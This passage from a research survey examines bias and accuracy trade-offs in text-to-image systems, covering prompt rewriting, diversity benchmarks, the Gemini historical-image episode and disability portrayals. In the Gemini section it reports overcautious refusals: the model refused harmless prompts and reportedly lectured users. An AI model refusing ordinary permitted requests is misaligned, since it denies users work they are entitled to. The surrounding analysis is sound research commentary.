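*Aligned but Stereotypical?* proposes a remedy called FairPro, which writes a new system prompt for every request. The image system's own language model receives the user's prompt and a fixed instruction to look for likely stereotypes, missing diversity and cultural assumptions, then writes a system prompt meant to avoid them. The system processes the user's original words under this new system prompt, and the image generator stays the same. If the user asks for a female data engineer, FairPro should keep her gender and vary only what the prompt leaves open.

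The researchers compared FairPro with simpler fixes on the 256 plain occupation prompts. "Match" is a CLIP score for how well the image fits the prompt. Higher scores mean a closer fit.

| Setting | Qwen-Image, bias | SANA 1.5, bias | Qwen-Image, match | SANA 1.5, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.277 | 0.275 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.272 | 0.269 |
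| One fixed fairness prompt | 0.880 | 0.872 | 0.277 | 0.275 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt instead | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.293 | 0.308 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 | 0.277 | 0.262 |

The fixed fairness prompt, used for every request, made both models' output more skewed. Rewriting the user's prompt had almost no effect, and one example suggests why. The rewriter changed "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which varies the location but specifies nothing more about the person.

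FairPro reduced bias the most. It left the match between images and prompts unchanged in Qwen-Image but lowered it by about 5% in SANA 1.5. Scores on GenEval, a separate test of whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement, fell slightly, from 0.877 to 0.874 for Qwen-Image and from 0.785 to 0.784 for SANA 1.5.

A system that scores 0.746 is still heavily skewed. Across all the prompts, FairPro lowered the gender score from 0.925 to 0.816 in Qwen-Image and from 0.906 to 0.771 in SANA 1.5. The paper uses three gender categories and treats equal shares of all three as the ideal. If the score uses straight-line distance from that ideal, even an equal split between men and women would score 0.5. On that assumption, the change in Qwen-Image is like going from 95% of one gender to 87% on every prompt, and in SANA 1.5 from 94% to 84%. Age scores hardly changed in either model.

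The extra step took about 1.6 seconds, which made generation 5% slower in Qwen-Image and 23% slower in SANA 1.5. OpenAI cited latency when it launched DALL·E 3 without a second rewriter, and that concern would matter more for a fast image model than for a slow one.

### Asking for diversity in the prompt

Users can also ask for diversity themselves. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models and five occupations: CEO, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete. Each occupation had a plain prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and a second prompt that added instructions to show a single person, ensure diversity of gender and ethnicity "across the batch", avoid stereotypes and use a realistic style. Each model made ten images per prompt, about 500 in all, and at least two people labelled each image.

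The table shows their results averaged over the five occupations. The middle column gives the average distance from an even split of women and men, where 50 means every occupation showed only one gender. The last column includes only people labelled Asian, Black or White.

| Model | Women, plain and diversity prompts | Points from an even split, plain and diversity prompts | White, plain and diversity prompts |
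|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 64%, 72% | 22, 30 | 4%, 16% |
| Imagen 4 | 58%, 84% | 32, 38 | 66%, 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57%, 60% | 31, 30 | 76%, 42% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40%, 78% | 50, 36 | 66%, 0% |
| Grok-2 Image | 40%, 82% | 50, 48 | 68%, 8% |

The diversity prompt raised the share of women in every model's images, but only Stable Diffusion XL Turbo moved much closer to an even split. Grok-2's images of CEOs and software engineers went from all men to all women. DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4 ended up further from an even split than they started.

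The instruction to avoid stereotypes mostly failed in occupations that the models associate with women. With the diversity prompt, every teacher was a woman in four of the five models, and every nurse was a woman in three. The main exception was Imagen 4, where the share of women among nurses fell from 100% to 40%. The prompt seems mainly to have made the models show women and people of color, whatever the usual stereotype of the job.

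The wording of the instruction may have caused some of the overshoot. In the example code that Raza and colleagues published, each request produces one image, so the model can only apply the word "diversity" to that image and can't balance it against the rest of the batch. If the instruction makes a woman much more likely than a man each time, ten requests can easily yield ten women. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's images remained uniform within each occupation, with nurses going from all White to all Black and teachers from all White to all Asian.

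Ten images are too few to measure modest changes. A model that showed women half the time would produce three or fewer women, or seven or more, in about a third of sets of ten. But chance can't plausibly explain a change from no women to ten. Some published shares, such as 29% and 43%, can't come from ten images, so the researchers must have left some images out of those counts.

Another problem with the DALL·E 3 results is that the API rewrote both prompts before the model received them, and the example code saves the image but not the rewrite. With plain prompts, about 84% of the people were Asian, whereas OpenAI's own tests of DALL·E 3 the same year found mostly white people. The rewrites might explain the difference, but nobody can check this without them.

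### The Social Stereotype Index

Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, created the Social Stereotype Index to cover clothing, settings and poses as well as gender and race. A judge answers a list of N yes-or-no questions about whether an image reinforces a stereotype, for example about gender, props or body language. The index is the share of yes answers:

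SSI = (1/N) · Σ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The list has 12 questions for nationalities, nine for occupations and ten for adjectives such as "rude" or "beautiful".

Barve and colleagues ran 100 short prompts through three systems, with four images per prompt. GPT-4o then rewrote each prompt to reduce stereotypes while keeping its meaning, and the systems generated new images.

| Type of prompt | All three systems, before and after | Stability AI Core, before and after | Midjourney 6.1, before and after | DALL·E 3, before and after |
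|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.36, 0.14 | 0.36, 0.10 | 0.32, 0.16 | 0.39, 0.19 |
| Occupation | 0.35, 0.11 | 0.38, 0.10 | 0.37, 0.13 | 0.31, 0.12 |
| Adjective | 0.37, 0.18 | 0.37, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.16 | 0.37, 0.16 |

Overall, the index fell by 61% for nationalities, 69% for occupations and 51% for adjectives. However, GPT-4o both determined how to remove stereotypes and judged whether they were gone. Two of the researchers checked its judgments for 90 sets of images and agreed with about 88% of them. Their check makes large errors less likely, but they had also helped design the method.

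The index weights every question equally, so it can fall sharply even when the person shown stays the same. After rewriting, the prompt "a musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, but at a public concert instead of alone in a studio. Dietitians were still all women, and furious people were still all men. If an image of a dietitian is flagged on five of the nine questions and rewriting the prompt fixes the background, props and gesture, the score falls from 0.56 to 0.22 even though the dietitian is still a woman.

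The rewritten prompts also removed details that made pictures specific. Images of Bangladeshi people had mostly shown markets and rural scenes. After GPT-4o rewrote the prompt to describe a confident, smartly dressed person in a city, the images showed skylines, social events and corporate offices. Many Bangladeshis work in offices, but showing only offices replaces one narrow portrayal of the country with another. The new images also often showed a group when the prompt specified one person. For "a photo of a felon", the index fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the pictures no longer clearly showed a felon.

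In interviews, 17 people in the US each compared images generated from the original and rewritten versions of nine prompts. They preferred the rewritten set in 47% of the 153 comparisons and the original in 43%, with no clear preference in the rest. The difference is too small to show a preference either way. Some participants liked the stereotyped images because they matched their expectations. One was disappointed to see no men among the "beautiful" people, and another came to prefer the more varied set after seeing it. The interviews mostly show what viewers found recognisable. An East Asian participant who was unsure what Bangladeshi people look like relied on memories of Indian friends, so this participant's preference would be weak evidence of whether Bangladeshis would find the pictures accurate.

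### When a correction brings a new stereotype

Adding a word to a prompt to correct one trait can change others. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, the prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair, although it mentioned neither race nor hair. To test this effect, the paper added one trait to each occupation prompt and measured the skew in the traits the prompt left unspecified. According to the second automatic judge, that skew rose in five of six models. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, it rose from 0.773 to 0.821. A rewriter that adds only gender can therefore make race or age less varied.

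The new stereotype may also affect the depicted person's mood or surroundings. In *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, de Groote and Riccio watched ten artists use up to ten images each to try to get the pictures they wanted from Stable Diffusion 3. One artist asked for a female AI researcher and kept getting polished white women in bright offices. When the artist added "Japanese", it appeared to be dark outside the office, which the artist took as a reference to overwork in Japan.

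Another artist described a café owner who was tired after a long shift and changed only the woman's background. The blonde owners often smiled and posed despite the instruction, while the Gambian and Latin American owners looked serious and absorbed in their work. Judged by a count of skin tones, this would have been an improvement in diversity. A third artist wanted a picture of a gay man who wasn't muscular. Asking for other body types led to more nudity, and the model kept producing sexualised figures even after the artist specified "fully clothed".

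These cases come from a few images each, and the artists chose subjects they expected the model to get wrong. The cases show that such substitutions happen but not how often, and the dark office could be a chance result.

A larger experiment found a similar problem in pictures without people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked five models for everyday objects "for" a particular group, such as a car for women or a laptop for elderly people. They generated 20 images for each prompt, 8,000 in total. A vision-language model, which can describe images in words, recorded features such as color and body type. In about 27% of the combinations of model, object, prompt and feature, all 20 images had the same value. For example, every laptop that Flux.2 Pro made for women was rose gold.

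Choi and colleagues then added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to some of the most stereotyped prompts, covering cars and sofas in three models. They measured the gap between groups by comparing how often each feature appeared. They also measured concentration within each group as 1 minus normalised entropy, so a score of 1 means all the images share the same feature.

| Model | Change in the gap between groups | Change in concentration within groups |
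|---|---|---|
| Flux.2 Pro | −34.7% | −5.5% |
| GPT Image-1 | −32.8% | +9.9% |
| Qwen-Image | −24.6% | +19.3% |

The gap between groups shrank in all three models. In Flux.2 Pro, the objects for each group also became more varied, as a user would hope. In GPT Image-1, the cars for men and women instead both became more like one standard car. A test that only compared the groups would have given the two models similar scores.

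Asking for "a wide range of styles" worked less well: it reduced the gap by only 11.6% on average, and concentration still rose by 6.8%. The changes in concentration were not statistically significant across the three models together, so the evidence for a more uniform default is weaker than the evidence for a smaller gap. Choi and colleagues tested only objects, though the results from Stable Diffusion XL Turbo suggest that rewriting might have the same effect on people.

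### What users can see and switch off in late 2026

Rewriting a prompt can improve the result when the request is vague but make it worse when the request is precise. Popular AI cites a study in which 1,891 participants tried to reproduce target images. Participants did better with DALL·E 3 than with DALL·E 2, but automatic rewriting removed 58% of that advantage. Someone trying to show a particular person also needs precision, so it matters whether users can see the rewritten prompt or turn rewriting off.

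DALL·E 3's API customers could see the rewritten prompt but could not turn rewriting off. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* guide stated that rewriting applied by default to every DALL·E 3 request on its Azure cloud service and that the response included the new prompt. In the forum thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, customers asked OpenAI for an off switch. As a workaround, an OpenAI employee suggested telling the rewriter that the user was testing very simple prompts and that it must not add any detail. A user in the thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API* reported that this worked fairly well but that the prompts still changed at times.

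Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on Azure on 4 March 2026, and its customers now use OpenAI's newer image models. The table shows what is known about the main routes.

| Route | Can the user see the rewritten prompt? | Can the user switch rewriting off? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT app | Not in the 2024 test of DALL·E 3, unknown for current models | Unknown |
| OpenAI's Responses API | Yes | Unknown, but programmers can call the Image API instead |
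| OpenAI's Image API | Only if the response includes it | No chat model comes first, but whether any other rewriting occurs is unknown |
| Google's API for Imagen versions with a rewriter | Only if the original had fewer than 30 words | Yes |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Yes, if the user runs a rewriter that produces text | Yes |

The Image API entry is uncertain because OpenAI's *Images* reference page lists the rewritten prompt as an optional part of the response. If the rewritten prompt is missing, the model may have received the user's exact words, or the service may have rewritten them without returning the result.

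The rewritten prompt also doesn't reveal the instructions used to produce it. Outsiders learned about DALL·E 3's instructions mostly through leaks, which Willison (2023) discussed in *Now add a walrus* within weeks of the launch. A customer can see that one rewrite added a South Asian man, but needs many rewrites of the same prompt to estimate how often that happens. People who run SANA 1.5 or Qwen-Image themselves can read the full system prompt and replace it, as the FairPro researchers did.

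## Gemini's false historical images and tests of accuracy

Any measure that varies people's appearance when a prompt doesn't specify it can also produce false images of people whose appearance is known from history. Google's Gemini chatbot over-corrected in this way in February 2024, and Google stopped it from generating pictures of people for six months.

### From launch to relaunch

At the start of February 2024, Google used its Imagen 2 model to add image generation to its chatbot Bard, which it soon renamed Gemini. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* described adversarial testing before the launch and filters to prevent images of named people. Users could still ask for a role, such as a pope or a king.

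Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reports that social media users began pointing out on 21 February that Gemini showed the US founding fathers as people of color. Other widely shared images showed Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. Quartz describes a user who asked for a pope and received a female pope and a Black pope. Another asked for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king" and received a female ruler and racially diverse men. Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) also mentions complaints about non-historical images, namely that requests for straight couples produced gay couples.

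Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February. Four days later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly". He expected image generation of people to return within a few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). It returned in late August with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying subscribers writing in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets and more adversarial testing, but gives no accuracy results. The relaunched feature did not support photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of minors.

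Nobody outside Google knows how often Gemini made these mistakes. People shared the most striking images, and Associated Press reporters could not verify which prompts had produced them (*Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*). Shortly before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several other open subjects, and Gemini produced white people (*Google takes down Gemini AI image generator*, 2024), so Google's changes to diversify people did not remove white people from the results of every open prompt.

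### What Google confirmed and what outsiders inferred

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He confirmed that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. He said the tuning did not account for cases that clearly should not show a range, and that the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

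Raghavan did not explain what "tuning" meant. It could refer to post-training, instructions for the chat model, or both. His post never mentions prompt rewriting, an explanation that came from people outside Google. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told the Post that Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts, so that "portrait of a chef" became a portrait of an Indigenous chef. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* presents rewriting as fact and compares it with the edits its writer had seen ChatGPT make for DALL·E 3.

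Prompt rewriting is a plausible explanation, since Google documents a rewriter for later versions of Imagen. But the images alone can't establish it, as with Adobe Firefly, because post-training could have had the same effect. Captured prompts from Gemini, like those programmers obtained from DALL·E 3, would be much better evidence.

Prompt rewriting also doesn't explain the refusals very well. Platformer attributes Gemini's apparent refusal to show white men to rewritten prompts, but refusals normally come from the chat model or a filter, not from the component that rewrites prompts. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, a critical commentary, treats the refusals as the more serious fault and describes Gemini as lecturing users who asked for white people while readily drawing people of other races. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any group. Platformer thought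 a bug more likely than a deliberate policy, but Google did not publish the instructions or tests that would show which it was.

### When a prompt has already specified the person

A system that diversifies people whenever the prompt doesn't state their race or gender will fail on many historical prompts. Suppose it gives each of four founding fathers one of five ancestries, including white, with equal probability. All four will be white in only one picture out of 625, on average. To avoid this, the system has to recognise that "founding fathers" implies race and gender without stating them.

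*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) identifies several ways a prompt can do this. A word's meaning may include the trait, as with "actress." An institution's rules may restrict who can hold a role, as with popes, or no one from a group may have held it, as with women and the US presidency so far. A phrase such as "Maasai person" specifies an ethnic group and, indirectly, a place.

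Many prompts fall between open and closed. "A Roman soldier" rules out some appearances but allows considerable variety, since the empire covered parts of three continents. Showing soldiers who all look alike could be as misleading as showing an implausible mix. An accurate portrayal has to reflect who served and in roughly what proportions, which is much harder than recognising a famous group.

### The factuality tax

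*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known controlled test. It covers 756 groups of participants in historical events, 600 for race and 156 for gender. The researchers used GPT-4o to propose events from different periods and cultures, then to label, from Wikipedia passages, which races or genders took part and which was the most common. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

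Wan and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures of each group, with and without a request for diversity. One version of the request added "from diverse racial groups" to the prompt. The other told the model that anyone could hold the role irrespective of skin color or race. FairFace then classified the faces. The main measure of accuracy for an image is

accuracy = (groups correctly present + groups correctly absent) / all groups.

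A picture can score fairly high even when everyone in it is of the wrong race, because the score counts all seven of FairFace's racial categories, including those correctly left out. If only white people took part in an event, a picture of white, Black and East Asian people gets five of the seven categories right and scores 71%. A picture of only Black people also scores 71%, because its only two errors are omitting white people and adding Black people.

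The table gives the results for DALL·E 3. In cells with two figures, the first is for the "diverse groups" wording and the second for the "irrespective" wording. The third column converts the published difference in diversity into a number of racial groups.

| Prompt | Race accuracy | Extra racial groups per image, on average | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity request | 64.9% | 1.3 | 78.4% |
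| Diversity request | 56.6%, 56.4% | 2.0, 2.2 | 71.7%, 69.7% |
| Diversity request with step-by-step reasoning | 64.8%, 62.9% | 1.5, 1.6 | 70.0%, 71.8% |
| Diversity request with facts from a language model's memory | 66.1%, 60.9% | 1.5, 1.8 | 80.2%, 78.1% |
| Diversity request with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6%, 69.5% | 1.0, 1.0 | 77.5%, 79.3% |

Asking for diversity lowered race accuracy by about eight percentage points, so the average picture got roughly 0.6 more of the seven categories wrong. Wan and colleagues report an average fall of 11% across race and gender, relative to the starting score. In Stable Diffusion 2, race accuracy fell by only three to five points, from 63.7%.

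The starting scores are surprisingly low. DALL·E 3 got about two and a half racial categories wrong per picture even without a request for diversity. OpenAI's own rewriting may be part of the reason, since it probably diversified people anyway, but it can't explain the similar score for Stable Diffusion 2, which had no rewriter. Both models may have lacked information about the events. FairFace's errors would also lower the scores, because one misread face in a crowd can add a group that isn't there.

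The request for diversity made the racial mix more varied in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those. In the other 36.2%, accuracy did not fall, as could happen if the real participants were a racially mixed group.

The gender results warrant some caution because one row is probably a copying error. For the "diverse groups" wording, the paper gives DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 identical scores on all four measures, to two decimal places.

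### Giving the rewriter facts first

Wan and colleagues' fix is to have a language model identify who took part in the historical event before it writes the image prompt. The model then adds the relevant facts to the prompt, along with the request for diversity. In one version these facts come from the model itself, and in the other they come from retrieved Wikipedia passages. The Wikipedia version raised race accuracy four to five points above its level when the prompt had no diversity request.

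Telling the language model to think step by step helped with race but hardly at all with gender. In some cases it correctly identified that only men had taken part in an event, but still planned how to add women because the prompt called for diversity.

The Wikipedia version searched for passages with the same procedure that Wan and colleagues had used to create the benchmark's labels, so it could often find the source of the right answer. It wouldn't have this advantage in ordinary use. Even so, it got about two of the seven racial categories wrong per picture. The benchmark contains no open prompts such as "a doctor", so it doesn't test whether the repair preserves variety where a user would want it.

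### Testing open and closed prompts together

*Beyond Overcorrection* fills this gap with DivBench, a set of 60 short prompts. Twenty leave gender and race open, such as "farmer" and "CEO", 20 specify gender and 20 specify race. For each prompt, Friedrich and colleagues compared the traits a model showed with the traits that fit:

precision = correct traits shown / all traits shown,

recall = correct traits shown / all traits that fit.

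A model that shows both men and women for "pope" has a precision of 1/2 for gender, which indicates over-correction. A model that shows only men for "CEO" has perfect precision but a recall of 1/2.

Friedrich and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt with each of nine models. Nearly all the models had high precision and much lower recall, meaning they rarely added people who didn't fit but often left out people who did. Adobe Firefly, the exception, over-corrected more than the others but had the highest recall and the best combined score. Imagen 3, the model behind Gemini's relaunch, followed the majority pattern. Google may have become more careful about adding variety, but this result isn't evidence of a change because Friedrich and colleagues did not test Imagen 2 or the Gemini app.

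They also tried three ways of diversifying Stable Diffusion 3.5's images. The first steered images towards a random gender or race regardless of the prompt, which increased variety but produced people who didn't fit the prompt. The other two had a language model repeatedly complete a sentence about which genders and ancestries the subject could have, then took a majority vote. One used the result to steer the image, and the other used it to rewrite the prompt. Rewriting the prompt gave the highest precision and recall, both better than the unmodified model's.

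That is good evidence that a system can become more varied and more accurate at the same time, at least on simple prompts. But DivBench contains only 60 short descriptions, and some of its labels are debatable. For example, it lists "olympic medal winner" among the prompts that specify race. The formulas also appear to count each trait once per prompt, however many images show it. If so, one misclassified face in 100 images of popes could halve the precision for that prompt.

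There may be no reliable standard for judging images of everyday scenes from the past. *Synthetic History* (2025) tests how models portray broad periods and activities, and compares the people in the images with a language model's estimate of who would plausibly have been there. The paper calls this baseline a coarse approximation. The comparison may catch extreme errors, but it would miss those that also appear in the language model's estimate.

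### Where the trade-off is unavoidable

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, prove that accuracy and variety conflict when a question has one right answer. If a system with k possible answers is right a share a of the time, its normalised entropy can be at most

H_max = −[a · log a + (1 − a) · log((1 − a) / (k − 1))] / log k.

With two genders and 90% accuracy, the limit is 0.47. At 100% accuracy it is 0, because every answer is the same. The limit applies to each question separately, so a system can show only men as founding fathers and an even mix of men and women as doctors without exceeding it.

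Huang and colleagues also scored four image models using 19 US statistics. To test accuracy, they asked for portraits of a person representing, for example, the highest poverty rate. To test fairness, they described everyday situations that might bring out a stereotype, such as one involving someone likely to shoplift.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | – |
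| DALL·E 3 | 58% | 30% | 91% |
| Midjourney | 49% | 25% | 88% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 52% | 23% | 87% |
| FLUX 1.1 Pro | 49% | 24% | 61% |

Only DALL·E 3 did clearly better than guessing. The rankings are less useful than the proof, however, because both scores have flaws. The portraits are a poor test of accuracy because no single person can represent a poverty rate. A model gets a perfect accuracy score by always drawing the group with the highest rate, which is close to a definition of stereotyping. A high fairness score is also too easy to get, since a model that draws a man every time gets a perfect score for gender.

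### OpenAI's score for expected attributes

In its March 2025 addendum, OpenAI reported an automated test of "ahistorical and unrealistic bias". The prompts describe people whose traits should not vary, and OpenAI's examples are "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". The score is how often the people's traits match the expected ones. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o scored 97%. OpenAI said that GPT-4o "saturates" the test, meaning that the test has little room left to measure further improvement.

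The average may include serious failures on a few prompts. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or how many there were. If it used 100, GPT-4o could have made occasional mistakes on all of them, or failed every time on three and never on the rest. Famous groups are also the easiest cases, because the training data contain many pictures of them. A model could portray the founding fathers accurately and still be wrong about the participants in a lesser-known revolt.

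OpenAI also chose only groups that it considers uniform, so a system that never diversifies anyone could get a perfect score. The test can't detect the opposite error, showing a historically mixed group as all white. Differences like these help explain why DALL·E 3 scored 92% on OpenAI's test but 65% on race in Wan and colleagues' test, which included mixed groups and counted every racial category.

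Even a small error rate can produce many false images when a product is widely used. People create 4 billion images each week with OpenAI's products. If one in a thousand of those showed a group like those in the test, an error rate of 3% would mean 120,000 false images a week.

OpenAI's cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 do not include this score. The web search in version 2.0's thinking mode resembles Wan and colleagues' repair and might help with obscure events, but OpenAI has not published a test of whether it does.

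### Two readings of the Gemini case

Some people see the Gemini images as proof that diversification distorts, and the experiments support part of this view. When Wan and colleagues asked for diversity without supplying facts, accuracy fell, and random steering had a similar effect on DivBench. A developer that diversifies people by default also overrides what its model would otherwise draw, usually without telling the user.

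Others think Google's method was just crude. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the intervention "wasn't exactly elegant" and that the problem was solvable with a lot of work. He suspected that Google's staff lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* argues more broadly that both the models and the fixes for their biases are brittle.

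The evidence favours the second reading for prompts with a clear answer. Rewriting prompts to suit their context made Stable Diffusion 3.5's images both more varied and more accurate. GPT-4o also showed a wider range of people than DALL·E 3 on open prompts and made fewer errors on closed ones, although the two systems differ in many other ways. Leaving a model's defaults alone also leads to inaccurate images, because a model that draws every doctor as a white man misrepresents doctors.

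Neither reading settles what a system should do when people disagree about whether a prompt is closed. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, point to the musical *Hamilton*, in which people of color play the founding fathers to wide acclaim. They argue that historically inaccurate casting isn't always a problem, and that developers can't cleanly separate prompts that should produce a range of people from prompts that shouldn't.

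Shaw and colleagues had 29 people make collages with four image tools. One silently rewrote prompts for diversity, using instructions that had reportedly leaked from DALL·E. Another offered competing interpretations of the prompt, with reasons drawn from Wikipedia, and let the user choose one before it made images. When participants added an image to their collage, they gave diversity as a reason 28% of the time with the silent rewriter and 48% with the tool that offered interpretations. They often rejected the silent rewriter's images as inaccurate or inauthentic. The study is small, and the rewriter only imitated what Gemini may have done, but it suggests that people are more willing to accept an unexpected portrayal when they can see the reason for it and choose it themselves.

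*Hamilton* also differs from the Gemini images because its producers chose the casting deliberately and the audience knows it, whereas the Gemini user had asked for a historically accurate king. OpenAI's stated policy in 2025 likewise depended on the user's request. A user who asks for the founding fathers should get a historically accurate picture unless they ask for Black founding fathers.

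## Disability in Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3

The prompt "a person with a disability" could refer to someone with blindness, deafness, depression, a missing limb or many other conditions. Unlike a prompt for the founding fathers, it has no historical record to settle who should appear in the picture. Because the prompt leaves the disability open, a system has a default depiction of disability, just as it has one of a doctor. OpenAI's published demographic results cover gender, race and skin tone but not disability, so the evidence has to come from other researchers.

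Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, compared two systems with very different mitigations. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) is an open-weight model whose developer did little beyond filtering the training data. DALL·E 3 had OpenAI's data filters, a prompt rewriter, and checks on inputs and outputs. The researchers examined which disabilities the two systems show by default and whether stronger mitigations change the mood of the pictures.

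### Which disability appears by default

In the first experiment, each system made 100 images of "a person with a disability" and 100 each of a person with a mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. Tian and colleagues used CLIP to compare every image from the general prompt with every image from the three specific prompts.

| Similarity to "a person with a disability" | SDXL | DALL·E 3 |
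|---|---|---|
| Person with mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blind person | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Deaf person | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Both systems drew a disabled person most like someone with a mobility impairment. To measure how strongly, the study subtracts the average of the other two similarities:

SDXL: 0.901 − (0.808 + 0.823) / 2 ≈ 0.086,

DALL·E 3: 0.844 − (0.800 + 0.794) / 2 ≈ 0.047.

By this measure, DALL·E 3's lean towards mobility impairment was about half as strong as SDXL's. Its images also varied more. For deafness, the similarity scores spanned 0.28, compared with 0.19 in SDXL.

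The smaller lean does not necessarily mean that DALL·E 3 showed fewer wheelchairs, because more varied rooms and lighting would lower all the CLIP similarities and could also shrink the differences between them. Counting the wheelchairs in the 200 images from the open prompt would have shown directly whether there were fewer, but Tian and colleagues did not examine assistive devices.

Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) come closer to such a count in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, a much larger benchmark of 119,680 images from 17 models, including SDXL, FLUX.2, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini. They cropped each image to the largest person in it and used software to sort the crops into ten clusters of similar pictures. Wheelchairs dominated two of these clusters. The published percentages imply that those two clusters contained about 81% of the images of "mobility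 impaired" people and 73% of the images of "disabled" people, but only about 15% of the images of "impaired" people. A prompt rewriter that replaced "disabled" with its near-synonym "impaired" could therefore change the portrayal without adding any detail.

For comparison, Lichtenberg and colleagues cite US figures in which 28.7% of adults have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility impairment. So roughly 43% of disabled adults have a mobility impairment, and many of them don't use a wheelchair. Cognitive disabilities are slightly more common, at 13.8%, but the benchmark leaves them out because they are harder to see in a picture.

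The word "disabled" also changed the person's apparent age. Older white women were 11.4 times as common in images of disabled people as in images from matching prompts that mentioned no disability, while young white women were less than a third as common. Disability becomes more common with age, so some of this shift could be accurate, but the study has no population figures by age for comparison. *Disability Representations* (2024), an earlier test of four models, found that they mostly showed disabled people as elderly, sad-looking wheelchair users. Its conclusion mentions some signs of mitigation but expresses doubt that the attempts were sufficient.

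Lichtenberg and colleagues also found that stereotyped pictures get better scores for matching the prompt. The two wheelchair clusters had the highest average CLIP match with the disability label, at 0.24 and 0.22, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the rest. They also had the least variety, measured with the Vendi score:

VS = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ ),

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between images, scaled to add up to 1. The result is roughly the number of distinct kinds of picture in a set. It was 1.96 for both wheelchair clusters and as high as 2.86 elsewhere. A developer that generates several candidates and delivers the one with the best match score could therefore make the wheelchair default stronger, even if it never intended to change how disabled people look.

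### Software and people disagree about mood

The second experiment by Tian and colleagues covered bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety disorders, with 100 images of each from both systems. BLIP, a program that answers questions about pictures, gave one-word answers to three questions about each image. A second program, trained on tweets, classified each answer as negative, neutral or positive.

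| Question | SDXL: negative, neutral, positive | DALL·E 3: negative, neutral, positive |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mood | 99.3%, 0%, 0.7% | 88.0%, 2.0%, 10.0% |
| Atmosphere of the setting | 26.7%, 73.3%, 0% | 23.0%, 70.0%, 7.0% |
| Emotion in the face or body | 2.7%, 97.0%, 0.3% | 1.0%, 93.3%, 5.7% |

DALL·E 3's images look somewhat less negative than SDXL's on all three questions, but the answers differ far more between questions than between systems. In the SDXL images, the mood was almost always negative, but people's emotions were almost always neutral, so a researcher who asked only about faces would have reported hardly any negativity.

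Human raters reached the opposite conclusion. Three people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, saw pairs of images of the same disorder, one from each system, and picked the one that conveyed the more negative emotion or mood. They picked DALL·E 3's image in 66 of 93 judgments (71%). They were also more confident in those choices, averaging 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when they picked SDXL's.

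Tian and colleagues attribute the conflict to setting, posture and lighting. DALL·E 3 often showed people with mental disorders alone and indoors, against dark or muted backgrounds, in poses that suggested sadness or anxiety. SDXL's pictures were more similar to one another, but their settings were less bleak. If BLIP relied mainly on faces, it would have missed much of what made DALL·E 3's pictures gloomy.

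The explanation is plausible, but it is based on looking at sample images rather than counting dark rooms or hunched figures. It also doesn't explain why BLIP's answers slightly favoured DALL·E 3, even though one of BLIP's questions was about the background. A simple test would be to show raters the same images with the backgrounds removed. If the settings caused the difference, raters should then choose DALL·E 3's images less often.

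A separate study, *Biases in an artificial intelligence image-generator's depictions of healthy aging and Alzheimer's*, compared DALL·E 3 with Midjourney and supports the finding about settings. DALL·E 3 showed people with dementia indoors more often, and both systems tended to show them sitting down. Both also showed more negative emotion for prompts about dementia than for prompts about older adults in general, and the difference was larger in DALL·E 3.

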